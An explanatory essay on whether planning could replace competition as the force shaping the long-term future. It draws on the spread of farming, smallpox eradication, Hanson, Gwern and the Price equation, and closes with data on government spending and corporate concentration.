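# Planning and Competition as Forces That Shape the Future, and Whether Central Control Could Replace Competition

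## The two forces and the argument about them

Writers on the long-term future often explain large historical changes by two forces, planning and competition. In planning, someone predicts the results of different actions and picks the one whose results fit an aim. In competition, rival organisms, firms, states or cultures struggle over limited space and resources, and whatever lasts and spreads prevails, whether or not anyone wanted it to. Some of these writers think a world government, or some other power without rivals, could one day replace competition with planning entirely, choosing a future and keeping it in place. Economists in the twentieth century debated a smaller version of this question, whether a state could run an economy without markets.

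### An unplanned change and a planned one

The rise of farming is the main historical example of a change that competition brought about and nobody planned. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* explains it through competition for land. Farming draws more food from a given piece of ground than hunting and gathering, so farming peoples grew more numerous and tended to win when growing populations fought over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, and after some thousands of years nearly everyone on Earth lived by farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called the switch "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi answers that it was not really a mistake because no one chose it, and Stone Age people had no way to put the question to humanity as a whole.

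Recent genetic work supports the example's claim that farmers replaced foragers, at least in Europe. In *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025) fitted simulations of farming's spread to ancestry estimates from 618 Neolithic individuals and to archaeological dates, which put the speed of the spread at about one kilometre a year. They concluded that farmers and foragers very rarely had children together, and that fewer than one farmer in a thousand converted a forager in any year. Farming therefore spread mostly with farmers and their children, and only a little by persuasion. The simulations include competition for resources but not warfare, so they support Assadi's emphasis on numbers without showing that fighting played a part.

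The evidence on health is more mixed. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found falling adult height in 14 analyses from several continents, but it also lists regions where height held steady or rose. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* likewise reports no sharp break in diet or infection in many places. Animal-borne disease seems to have come thousands of years after the first farms. Sikora, Canteri and colleagues (2025), in *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia*, searched the DNA of 1,313 ancient people for traces of microbes and detected animal-borne pathogens only from around 6,500 years ago, as livestock became widespread. The first farmers could hardly have taken this harm into account, which is one more reason to doubt that anybody chose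 it.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi acknowledges that no memoirs survive from people who became farmers against their wishes, and that farming may even have been the better life. The example would still support his argument, because he is concerned with whether anyone had the chance to choose, and a process that nobody chose can turn out well by luck.

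In the eradication of smallpox, by contrast, the aim came first. The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted it in 1959 after the Soviet Union proposed it. Little happened for years. *Smallpox* (Breman, 2021) describes a programme with few staff and almost no money, whose whole strategy was to vaccinate 80 percent of each population. In 1967 the WHO started again with a ten-year goal. Its staff surveyed the vaccine laboratories and found that no more than a tenth of the vaccine used in the affected countries met WHO requirements, so they standardized production and had reference centres in Canada and the Netherlands test the batches. Field teams stopped relying on mass vaccination and began to search for cases, isolate each patient and vaccinate everyone nearby. At one time 150,000 workers were going from village to village in the Indian subcontinent.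 The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated on 8 May 1980.

This is planning on a world scale, with a failed first attempt and a correction. Smallpox was also an unusually easy target. It has no animal host, anyone can recognize it, and a single dose of vaccine gives lasting protection; *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* counts all three among the reasons for success. More important here, eradication was easier because a country that got rid of smallpox gave up nothing to its rivals, whereas a people that gave up farming would have lost its land to neighbours who still farmed. Both the Soviet Union and the United States backed the programme in the middle of the Cold War.

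### The terms

Planning means choosing actions by predicting their results and comparing those results with an aim. The planner can be a person, a firm or a state. In central planning, one body plans for a whole economy or world, in place of many separate planners.

Competition is rivalry in which some units (organisms, firms, states, cultures) last or spread at the expense of others. It often produces selection, which is the change in a population that follows when its units differ, pass on their traits, and survive or spread at different rates because of those traits. In the farming case, some communities farmed and others foraged, children mostly inherited their parents' way of life, and farming communities outgrew the others because they farmed. Without inheritance, rivalry still produces winners but not selection. Lottery winners, for example, don't pass on an ability to win lotteries.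 Biologists developed the idea of selection for living things, and a Carnegie Endowment essay applies it to human culture and institutions, which also vary, get copied and face selective pressures.

An evolutionary future, in Assadi's sense, is one in which competition between actors drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The test is what the dominant actors would have chosen beforehand, because the people living at the end of the process may well have come to like the result. A chosen future can still include firms that compete for customers under laws written for that purpose, or a compromise that leaves every party a little unhappy. The term does not imply that the future is good or bad.

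A world government is a body with a monopoly on legitimate force over all of human civilization. Assadi adapts this from the sociologist Max Weber's definition of the state, dropping Weber's limit to a particular territory. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a broader term, the singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. A government of the Earth alone would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

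Lock-in means that some feature of the world, such as its ruling aims, stays the same for an extremely long time. Supremacy does not guarantee lock-in. Assadi imagines a world government that lasts a million years and then breaks up into competing states. That government would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time the Earth will remain habitable.

### Hanson on design and selection

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, contrasts the two forces in *Will Design Escape Selection?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He uses "design" for roughly what this report calls planning. He says that plans have often noticeably affected the details of history, but that competition and selection best explain its overall trends, among organisms and species, and later among cultures, empires, towns, firms and political factions.

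When people explain the future, especially one they hope for, they turn from competition to conscious planning. Hanson gives the example of the novelist H. G. Wells, who used selection to predict a dystopia in *The Time Machine*, but in *Things to Come* described a utopia where conscious planning had replaced destructive competition. Hanson's own forecasts rest mostly on selection, and other people often call them dystopian. He sees the same habit in how people talk about government today. Many would rather describe law and regulation as good people agreeing on how to live together than as the product of rivalry between parties, cities or nations.

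Hanson suggests that the taste for design is a return to forager attitudes. On this account, foragers made important decisions by consensus, appealed to the good of the whole community, and did not compete openly. Farming forced people to embrace competition, which they never much liked, and rising wealth has since let them drift back. Hanson explains many other modern trends the same way, including the spread of democracy and the fall in fertility.

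This is the weakest part of the post. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias objected that foragers left no written records and that the existing evidence points the other way. Even if Hanson is right about the psychology, it would explain why design appeals to people, not whether it can work. His actual argument against design is that the structures people build to overrule competition tend to rot, growing rigid and working less well as they age. Forager bands were too small to run into this problem. This is partly why Hanson doubts the long-term vision he now meets most often, in which a single artificial general intelligence (AGI) grows all-powerful and reshapes the universe to match its values. An AGI is an AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people.

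The claim about the past is much stronger, but it supports less about the future than it may seem to. As Assadi points out, for most of history nobody had the technology to run a world government. The long record of unchosen change therefore comes from a time when choosing was impossible. We can't tell from that record whether selection would still prevail if people could coordinate across the whole world.

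### The argument in seven steps

The argument that central control could replace competition has seven steps. It is reconstructed from the work of several writers, and no single author accepts all of it, though Bostrom probably comes closest. Much of the material for the early steps comes from Hanson, who rejects the conclusion.

1. Planning and competition are the main forces that shape the future. Hanson largely agrees, with competition well in the lead so far; the Overcoming Bias post *our eight great contests* divides the past into four eras (animal, forager, farmer and industry), each with one contest between individuals and another between groups. Assadi also leaves room for blind imitation, and the essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that the two forces separate cleanly, since planners such as firms depend on markets to weed out the bad ones.

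2. Planning's share is growing. Hanson accepts this for the last few centuries, in which governments came to manage more of life and private organizations grew much larger, as the Overcoming Bias post *Dangers of Competent Governance* describes. Assadi warns that the present slackening of competition may be temporary.

3. Competition left alone leads where few would choose to go, which gives people a motive for ending it. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, defends this as a possibility and not as a forecast: competition might favour beings that have no consciousness, or that do nothing but work. Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, two writers on AI and the long-term future, have argued that people with other values could compete hard for a time and act on those values once they were safe. Hanson dissents from another side, holding in the Overcoming Bias post *the past and future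 of good and evil* that culture now suffers from too little selection.

4. A central planner could do competition's work. The economist Oskar Lange defended a version of this claim for national economies, and Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek denied it. Hanson says in the Overcoming Bias post *A Governance Innovation Crisis* that nobody yet has a proven, competent way of governing on purpose what selection used to govern blindly, but hopes that futarchy, in which people vote on goals and betting markets pick the policies, could become one.

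5. Someone could end competition between powers. Bostrom thinks it "more likely true than not" that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Assadi leaves the matter open and names three things that might free the future from competitive pressure: a world government, strong agreements among many powers, or a lasting advantage of defence over attack.

6. A power without rivals could stay sound. Hanson denies it because of rot. Bostrom admits that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake it or set it an example, but warns against assuming that every singleton would have the faults of a large bureaucracy.

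7. Such a power could fix its aims for good. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman have examined how AGI might make this possible, and Assadi takes the idea seriously, since software need not age and its owners could reset it if its goals drifted. The economist Bryan Caplan fears the same kind of permanence in a totalitarian world state. Hanson is sceptical of the all-powerful, immortal AGI on which the most ambitious version depends.

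Some of these claims matter more to the conclusion than others. The historical trend is only supporting evidence, because a world government could arise by sudden conquest even if planning's share had not changed for centuries. The claim that competition leads somewhere unwelcome gives a reason to act but doesn't show that acting would succeed. The argument does require that the central power could do without the discipline of rivals, come to prevail everywhere, stay sound and keep its aims. All four must be true of the same power, and the last two are hard to combine. A government that stays sound by revising its aims whenever they go wrong has not kept them, but if it makes its aims impossible to revise, it may have no way to correct a mistake in them.

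## Are planning and competition two separate forces?

Most of history mixes planning and competition. A car company plans every model it makes and competes with other car companies. A legislature designs a market and then lets firms compete in it. The argument for central control treats planning and competition as separate forces, one of which could replace the other. That works well enough for smallpox and early farming, but if the two are nearly always mixed, it isn't obvious what it would mean for planning to replace competition.

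### Two explanations of how things turn out

*Intelligence or evolution*, a short post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, asks whether a future outcome is better explained by someone having wanted it or by selective forces having favoured it. Both explanations can be true of the same events seen at different scales. To keep the distinction sharp, the post makes the alternatives mutually exclusive, so that either someone was trying to produce the outcome or no one was. That "someone" could be a single ruler or a few capable agents.

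One reason to think intelligence shapes the future is that people often get what they want by planning and reasoning. A more theoretical reason is that an ideal rational agent corrects its beliefs towards accuracy and takes whatever actions it expects to satisfy its desires. The more capable such an agent becomes, the better its desires predict what happens, almost by definition.

As the author points out, both arguments leave out the other agents. Two equally capable agents with opposite desires can't both get their way, so even someone who knew exactly what each wanted couldn't predict what would happen. The case for evolution starts from this problem. Biological and cultural selection explain a good deal about which creatures and ideas are common today, and the present world looks more like a competitive marketplace than a single decision-maker. Anyone who extends this case to the future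 has to argue that no agent will get far ahead of the rest, and that the long trend towards larger cooperating units, from multicellular life through tribes and firms to civilizations, will reach a limit. The author does not claim to have shown either and remains highly uncertain about the answer.

The mutually exclusive version also has a problem, because nearly every outcome is one that somebody wanted. When two armies fight, the winner was trying to win. The classification also depends on how we describe the outcome. A farmer who cleared a piece of hunting ground was trying to get a field, but nobody was trying to turn almost the whole human species into farmers. The spread of farming therefore looks like intelligence if we consider each field separately, but like evolution if we consider it as a whole.

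It helps to ask whether the result would have changed if the people involved had wanted something else. If the people of one valley had wanted to go on foraging, farmers from the next valley would probably have moved in, and the world would have ended up farming anyway. But smallpox might still be killing people if the delegates to the 1959 World Health Assembly had not wanted to eradicate it.

### A slow test around a fast planner

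Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* combines the two explanations, describing many systems as two levels of optimization, one inside the other. (Reinforcement learning trains AI by reward.) The inner level is a planner or learner, such as a brain or a company's management. It works fast and needs little experience, but it can be badly wrong. The outer level is slow and wasteful, and it depends on real results such as death, bankruptcy, or failure to reproduce. It removes planners whose plans were bad enough, without proposing any plans itself.

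Gwern explains the need for both levels with an imaginary business whose managers get only one kind of feedback, whether the business goes bankrupt. Over many years they make millions or billions of decisions about products, premises, advertising and staff. The outcome gives them at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, and less if the answer was easy to guess beforehand. Even if there were only a million decisions, each between two options, a record of the better option in every case would take up to a million bits. If the business fails, the managers can't tell whether the cause was the accountant, the research budget, the choice of city or a war on another continent. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem.

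One bankruptcy reveals almost nothing about which decisions were good. Competition among a large population of firms can still produce learning, because good decisions will on average be more common among the survivors, even if nobody ever finds out which decisions they were. Gwern calls this way of learning "horrifically expensive & slow".

Some older AI experiments give a rough idea of how slow it is to learn from final outcomes alone. Salimans and colleagues (2017) had thousands of slightly different neural networks play Atari games and used only the final scores to improve them. According to Gwern, methods that trace a score back to the parts of the network responsible needed between a third and a tenth as many games. A program that plans can do better still. PILCO learns a model of its surroundings, then tries out actions inside the model. It could learn to balance a pole on a moving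 cart in as few as 10 attempts, while standard trial-and-error methods could struggle even after 10,000. But the modelling took so much computation that nobody could run PILCO on problems much harder than the pole.

Engineers can combine the two levels. Jaderberg and colleagues (2018) at the AI company DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag in teams. During a match, each agent learned from points, which came often, because learning from wins alone would have been too slow. But an agent could collect many points while its team lost, so after each set of matches the researchers replaced the weaker agents with altered copies of the stronger ones, judging strength only by wins.

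Gwern also thinks the planner must not be able to switch off the outer test, and cites a story from *The Gift of Pain* as evidence. Its author, Brand, worked on "pain prosthetics" for people who had lost the ability to feel pain through leprosy or diabetes. These were gloves and socks with sensors that warned of dangerous heat or pressure. Patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and the harm lay in the future. When the designers added electric shocks, patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing, and switched it back on.

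The outer test also has limits. It can be very slow. The retailer Sears took decades to fail, and a monopoly or a friendly regulator can protect a badly run firm for years. The test also measures only survival. Bankruptcy shows that a firm ran out of money, but not that its products were bad for anyone. The test can catch a planner's errors, but a planner with an aim other than survival can also fail it by pursuing that aim.

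Hanson describes a similar nesting on Overcoming Bias. Governments have usually faced rivals at a larger scale than their own, and they often use competition at a smaller scale inside. He adds that weak governance may be a large part of why the past had so much competition. If he is right, planning and competition aren't independent, because the amount of competition depends partly on how well people can govern.

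### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that makes the contrast more exact. It splits any change in the average of a trait into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the amount of the trait in one unit, such as an organism, a firm or a state. The growth factor w is the unit's later size, including any descendants, divided by its earlier size. A bar marks an average over all units, weighted by their starting sizes, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait. Δz is the change inside one unit, calculated as the later trait of the unit (or its descendants) minus the unit's earlier trait. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of wz minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when units with more of the trait tend to grow more. E(wΔz) is the average of each unit's growth factor times its internal change, so a change inside a fast-growing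 unit counts for more.

After the change, each unit counts in proportion to its new size, so the new average is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the old average z̄ leaves the covariance term, (E(wz) − w̄z̄)/w̄, plus E(wΔz)/w̄. The derivation uses no biology, and the equation can't turn out false. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes the equation's various forms as "simply notational descriptions for change".

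Suppose two groups start at equal size, and the trait z is the share of income each spends on weapons. One group spends 0.2 and stays the same size (growth factor w = 1.0). The other spends 0.4 and grows by half (w = 1.5). The average trait is 0.30 and the average growth factor is 1.25. The average of w times z is (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.40, and the product of the averages is 0.375, so the covariance is 0.025. Dividing by 1.25 gives 0.02, the change in the average trait. The average rises from 0.30 to 0.32, although neither group changed the share it spends, because the group that spends more now makes up 60 percent of the total instead of half.

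A planner who wants to hold the average at 0.30 has two ways to do it:

| What the planner does | Selection term | Internal change | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.02 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Makes every group cut its spending by 0.02 | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Equalizes the growth rates | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Both policies work for one round, but their later effects differ. If the planner cuts budgets and the groups keep growing at the old rates, the heavily armed group reaches 69 percent of the population in the next round, and selection raises average spending by another 0.018. The planner then has to keep ordering cuts until the heavily armed group is nearly the whole population and its spending has fallen from 0.40 to about 0.30. If new groups that spend more keep appearing, the cuts never stop. Equalizing growth rates ends the upward pressure for as long as the rates stay equal, but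 somebody then has to decide who may grow, which is a much more intrusive power than limiting budgets.

Planning can therefore enter through either term. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) gives an example in which planning is the whole of the selection term. A shop has three apples with qualities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a shopper takes the best one. Average quality is 0.5 in the shop and 0.9 in the basket. The whole rise of 0.4 is selection in Price's sense, and the shopper made that selection deliberately. If the shopper first squeezes every apple and lowers its quality by 0.05, the rise is only 0.35. The planned choice is then in the selection term and the accidental damage is in the other term, the reverse of the cut in weapons spending.

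The equation separates change by replacement from change by alteration, which is not the same as separating competition from planning. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) notes that alteration in culture includes forgetting as well as deliberate strategies. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each learning from five singers in the generation before, and tracked how unpredictable the songs were. In one run, learners tended to choose singers with intricate songs, so selection favoured intricacy. The songs still became simpler, because learners forgot the surprising parts and filled the gaps with something obvious. Unpredictability over time followed almost the same curve as in a run where learners preferred simple songs.

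This is a problem for anyone who infers selection from a historical trend, as Hanson does when he credits selection with the overall direction of history. A trend can occur with selection in its favour, without selection, or despite selection against it. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring which groups grew and which changed their ways. Geneticists have roughly done this for the spread of farming in Europe, where the growth of farming communities mattered far more than the conversion of foragers. We have no comparable measurements for most trends in law, religion or business.

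### Plans compete, and selection made the planners

A more radical objection is that planning is just selection among ideas. Frank gives this some mathematical support by showing that natural selection, many machine-learning algorithms and Bayesian updating share one structure. Bayesian updating multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by a factor that depends on how well the hypothesis predicted new evidence. Natural selection likewise multiplies each type's share of the population by its relative growth. When a manager considers ten plans and rejects nine, the process has the same form as when an environment kills nine of ten variants.

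Despite this likeness, planning and competition differ in an important way. The manager judges plans against an aim and drops some because of their predicted results, before anyone has acted on them, whereas competition removes units because of their actual results, with no aim involved. Predictions take few resources to make but can be wrong. Relying on actual results avoids that kind of error, but someone has to go bankrupt to produce them. Even if every prediction is correct, the two processes can favour different things, because a planner may prefer a plan that lowers its own chance of lasting.

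In Overcoming Bias' *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson writes that every decision involves both what we want and what we must accommodate. Rich people in a mild environment can concentrate on what they want, such as art, love or honour. But people want these things because such wants helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. On this view, a future that humanity chose would still be an indirect product of selection.

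That is true about origins, but selection gave people the capacity to want things without settling in advance everything they would come to want. Evolution designed the brain and then, as Gwern puts it, plays no role at "runtime", when faster learning takes over. The resulting behavior can go against selection, as in Nettle's example of small families. If a prestigious career leaves less time for children, and people copy the prestigious, a way of life that leaves fewer descendants can spread.

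Hanson's argument is stronger over long periods. A firm with slightly high costs will probably survive the next year, but it is less likely to stay profitable for decades, and the same is true of a species with a lasting disadvantage. Small differences compound, so if two groups start out equal and one grows 1 percent a year more slowly, the slower group still has about 47 percent of the total after ten years but less than 1 percent after five hundred. A plan that ignores competition can therefore succeed for a politician's whole career and still fail on the timescale that matters to someone who wants to fix the long-term future. Hanson complains that people who claim to take long views mostly debate what they want and assume that someone can overrule competition.

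One of his readers drew the opposite practical lesson. The reader argued that if competition is strong enough to drive the world to the same end whatever anyone does, nothing we do now matters, so we should plan for the case in which competition is weak. This seems like sensible advice about where to spend effort, but it isn't evidence that competition is weak.

### Competition that somebody set up

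Some competition is part of a plan. Assadi distinguishes competition that some actor set up deliberately, for a purpose, from competition that emerged from uncoordinated actions that served no coherent purpose. DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents are a very pure case of the first kind, since the researchers created the rivals, wrote the rules and decided what counted as winning. The presence of competition is therefore not evidence against planning.

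Most real cases are mixed. A government may create a market to get cheap goods, and the firms may then find that the cheapest way to make them poisons a river, which the government didn't intend. If the government sees the damage and could change the rules, but leaves them alone because it prefers cheap goods, then it has chosen the pollution too. If it wants to change them but fears that the factories would move abroad, it is constrained by competition between countries, which it didn't set up as it did the domestic market.

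Assadi's distinction thus has to be applied separately at each level, and the outermost level matters most. A planner who controls a contest can stop it, change its rules or ignore its result, but only as far as any larger contest in which the planner competes allows. In the weapons example, only someone with authority over both groups could equalize their growth rates.

### Chance, imitation and physical limits

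Two forces might also be too few. Frank adds a separate term for noise, which averages zero, to his general law of learning and selection. In a large population, luck tends to cancel out. Some careless firms survive and some careful ones fail, but across thousands of firms the careful ones can still do better on average. A contest between two superpowers has too few rivals for luck to cancel out. One assassination, storm or misread radar screen could decide it, and the winner's institutions would then spread even if they had nothing to do with the victory. This is a reason to be careful with the word "selection" when there are few rivals. The last round of competition before a world government, if one ever comes, would involve very few rivals and so a great deal of chance.

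Imitation is harder to classify because the answer depends on what we count as a unit. Suppose a band of foragers takes up farming after watching its neighbours. If the units are bands, this is alteration within a unit. If the units are ways of life, it is selection, because farming has gained followers at the expense of foraging. Nettle counts this second way in the song example, where a singer's fitness is the number of people who learn from that singer. Neither way of counting is wrong, but an author who switches between them can make any history look like the result of either force.

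People also seem to copy some traits that are not useful, without much thought. Assadi gives political constitutions and many features of the world religions as examples of things that last for centuries without obviously being the most competitive option. A constitution begins as a plan, but later generations mostly keep it because it already exists. Its survival can be called the founders' choice only in a weak sense, because they did not foresee most of what it would govern.

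Physical limits restrict what planners can achieve and what competitors can become. Smallpox had no animal host, which made the plan to eradicate it feasible. Selection can't increase a trait that no member of the population has. These limits rule out some futures, but planning, competition, imitation or luck still has to explain why one of the remaining futures came about.

### Do firms and cultures evolve?

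Gwern objects that competing firms and cultures may copy themselves too badly to evolve much. In Gwern's view, firms vary and face selection but don't replicate. A bacterium divides and leaves a near-perfect copy, but when a large company spins off a division, the new firm may have none of the qualities that made the parent successful. If firms did evolve, Gwern argues, the descendants of a single superb company from fifty years ago would by now have taken over every industry. Instead, large gaps in efficiency persist between firms, and successful ones grow sluggish and eventually lose to outsiders. Leaving aside gains from new technology, the average corporation looks little more efficient than it did fifty years ago.

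This may be too strong. Chains and franchises copy a working shop thousands of times, but they rely on manuals and inspectors, so the copying depends on planning. The Price equation also doesn't require reproduction; in Mann's shop example, every apple counts as its own descendant. If efficient firms keep their habits and grow while inefficient ones shrink, the covariance is positive and average efficiency rises. Gwern allows that bankruptcy keeps firms up to a baseline and may bring modest improvement. But improvements don't accumulate without good copying, because each generation can't start from the best of the last and improve on it. Competition among firms would then be better at removing failures than at building anything new.

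Gwern is just as doubtful that selection improves cultures. Large cultures rarely die out, and many last for millennia, so there are few rounds of selection. Each has thousands of beliefs and practices, most of which have little to do with whether it survives. Cultures also change quickly as fashions, neighbours and technologies change, so whatever selection achieves is soon lost. Gwern makes a partial exception for farming methods, where feedback is regular, the causes are fairly simple and everybody's life depends on the result. Traditional medicine has none of these advantages, and Gwern thinks hardly any of it works.

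Joseph Henrich, who studies cultural evolution, defends a more generous view. His best-known case is the preparation of manioc, a root that can release cyanide, which Lewens examines in detail in *Cultural selection*. Tukanoan women in Amazonia grate the roots and ideally leave the starch and fibre for 48 hours before baking them into bread. Bread baked after the full wait contains 3.2 percent of the root's original cyanide-producing compounds, compared with 7.4 percent after one day and 7.6 percent with no wait. Yet Henrich says the roots don't become noticeably less bitter during the wait, and slow cyanide poisoning takes so long to appear that nobody would connect it with the bread. He concludes that no individual worked out the method, and that cultural evolution produced it as people copied their mothers.

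Lewens agrees that the method built up over generations, but he argues that blind copying, which can preserve a practice, can't explain why anyone started to wait or why others took it up if nobody could tell that waiting helped. He suggests that a widespread liking for fermented food played a part, and that the copying was less blind than Henrich supposes, since people have some sense of which of their mother's actions matter. On this account, the cooks acted on purpose but nobody aimed to remove the last of the cyanide, so the method doesn't fit very well as either deliberate design or a blind contest.

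Theorists disagree about how far the idea of inheritance applies to culture. In *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, El Mouden, André and colleagues treat culture as an inheritance system somewhat independent of genes, with its own descent with modification, and use the Price equation to define terms such as cultural fitness. Nettle, one of the paper's four authors, later stressed the difficulties. For example, when two people argue about an idea until both have changed their minds, neither is the ancestor or the descendant, and there may be no fitness to count. Nettle thinks inheritance is a reasonable description of how children acquire the sounds of their first language, but a poor one for moral and political views.

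Selection accumulates improvements fastest when copying is accurate enough to keep what works but still inexact enough to produce something new. Firms and cultures probably copy too inaccurately for this, and future software may copy too exactly. A commenter on *Intelligence or evolution* argued that superintelligent AIs would hardly evolve at all, because they could use very little extra storage to copy themselves without error, which would leave selection with no new variation to work on. Another replied that perfect copying doesn't keep an agent's goals stable while its reasoning abilities change.

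### What remains of the two-force claim

The strong version of the claim is false because planning and competition are not separate causes whose shares add up to the whole of history. Each occurs inside the other, both can produce the same change through the same term of the Price equation, and luck and habit account for some of what is left. A figure such as "40 percent planned" would therefore not describe the world in any deep sense.

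Still, some outcomes depend on someone's aim, while others would have come about under almost any aims, because those who resisted them would have lost ground to those who did not. The end of smallpox is clearly the first kind, and farming is probably the second. Hanson and Assadi need only this distinction for most of what they say about the past, but Hanson's broader claims about cultural trends would need the sort of measurement that is available for farming and missing for most other cases.

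On this view, a central power could keep using competition in markets, elections and laboratories, provided it was the outermost level and faced no contest that it had not set up itself. In Gwern's terms, it would have escaped the slow outer test, at least as far as rivals are concerned. It could then pursue aims that competitors would stop it from pursuing today, but no rival would be there to remove it if its plans were wrong.

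## How much of the world is planned, and is the share growing?

In *Organizations and Markets* (1991), the economist Herbert Simon imagined a visitor from Mars viewing the Earth through a telescope that reveals social structures. Firms appear as solid green areas, with red lines between them for market transactions and pale blue lines inside them connecting bosses to workers. Most of the view is green, whether the visitor flies over the United States, the Soviet Union, urban China or the European Community, because almost everyone is an employee. The visitor might be surprised to hear people call this a market economy, and Simon himself preferred the term "organizational economy".

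Simon was describing developed economies. Over central Africa or the countryside of China and India, the visitor would see much less green and many small black dots, which are families and villages that supply most of their own needs. Much of the world is still like this. *Some Ruminations from Mars on Organizations and Informal Jobs* (2020) cites International Labour Organization figures showing that about 60 percent of the world's workers, and about 90 percent of those in low-income countries, have informal jobs. Fewer than a fifth of workers in low-income countries earn a wage or salary.

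People in the black dots plan too. A family that saves seed for next spring is choosing an action by its predicted result. Markets don't remove the need for plans either. Gwern points out in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that a company can hire a contractor to clean its offices, but the contractor still has to decide who cleans what and when, and doesn't auction the work among its janitors. Nearly everything people do is part of somebody's plan, so the share of activity that is planned would be close to 100 percent in any century. The green areas differ from the black dots in how many people and resources come under one plan, which we can at least try to measure.

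### Hanson on the growth of organizations

In the Overcoming Bias post *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson says that the growth in the scale of organizations is plausibly "THE great change of the industrial era", and that it caused the period's other changes more than they caused it. Most people would put steam engines or science first and treat big companies and governments as consequences.

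Hanson suggests three possible causes. Governance may have become much more competent relative to competition. People may have come to like it more, as part of the drift back to forager attitudes that he sees in many modern trends. Or coordination problems may have worsened as war, production, trade and culture spread over larger areas. He notes that ancient Egypt and China had more governance than most places because large-scale irrigation required coordination.

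The post leaves open which of these causes explain the growth of governance, but they lead to different expectations. If governance grew because it improved, organizations should keep growing as long as management keeps improving, and large ones should generally outdo smaller rivals. If it grew because people simply like it more, it can spread into areas where it works badly. If it grew because of larger wars and wider trade, its growth should speed up and slow down with them.

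### Government spending

Government spending is the easiest place to check, because the records go back to the nineteenth century. In *The Size of Government* (2020), Afonso, Schuknecht and Tanzi put average public spending in today's advanced economies at 11.1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) around 1870. It rose to 23.4 percent just before the Second World War, 27.9 percent in 1960 and 43 percent in 1980. It then nearly stopped rising, reaching 43.9 percent in 2017.

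Individual countries have followed quite different paths. This table shows government spending as a percentage of GDP. The figures up to 1996 come from Econlib's *Government Growth* and those for 2025 from the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* (2026). The two sources may define government slightly differently, so small differences between the last two columns mean little.

| Country | About 1870 | 1913 | 1937 | 1960 | 1980 | 1996 | 2025 |
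|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 12.6 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 34.6 | 46.1 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| Germany | 10.0 | 14.8 | 34.1 | 32.4 | 47.9 | 49.1 | 50.5 |
| Sweden | – | 10.4 | 16.5 | 31.0 | 60.1 | 64.1 | 49.4 |
| Japan | 8.8 | 8.3 | 25.4 | 17.5 | 32.0 | 35.9 | 36.9 |
| United Kingdom | 9.4 | 12.7 | 30.0 | 32.2 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| United States | 7.3 | 7.5 | 19.7 | 27.0 | 31.4 | 32.4 | 37.7 |

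Government spending as a share of GDP has stayed about the same in Britain for 45 years and has fallen a lot in Sweden. If the trend from 1960 to 1980 had continued, it would now be about two thirds of GDP in Britain and more than 100% in Sweden.

War explains some of the early growth. After the First World War, governments in Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom kept spending more than a quarter of GDP. But the fastest rise, 15 percentage points in 20 years, came in peacetime between 1960 and 1980, when governments were building welfare states. Afonso and colleagues link this rise to the popularity of Keynesian economics, and the later slowdown to growing scepticism about big government. The pattern seems to reflect changes in what people wanted more than changes in war or trade. It is harder to say whether governments also got better at governing. Afonso and colleagues find it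 difficult to conclude that high-spending countries have performed worse than low-spending ones, but that doesn't mean they performed better.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of planning. Social spending in the advanced economies grew from less than 1 percent of GDP in the late nineteenth century to almost a quarter in 2016, and is now more than half of all public spending. Public investment, meanwhile, fell from about 20 percent of public spending to well below 10 percent. When a state pays a pension, it decides who gets the money, but the pensioner decides what to buy. A government that spends 45 percent of GDP therefore directs much less than 45 percent of production. But a law that forbids building on farmland can shape a whole region at almost no cost to the treasury. Econlib warns that the size of government is only roughly associated with its scope, the number of separate matters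 it tries to influence.

### Large firms

For private organizations, the best long series comes from US tax records. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses old government tables that group corporations by size to estimate how much the largest ones held. The top 1 percent of corporations held 70 percent of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97 percent in 2018, while the share of the top 0.1 percent rose from 47 to 88 percent. By sales, the top 1 percent's share rose less, from 60 percent in 1959 to 80 percent in 2018. Manufacturing and mining became concentrated mostly before the 1970s, and services, retail and wholesale mostly afterwards. In farming, the top 1 percent of corporations held about a third of the sector's corporate assets in the 1930s and still held less than half in the 2010s.

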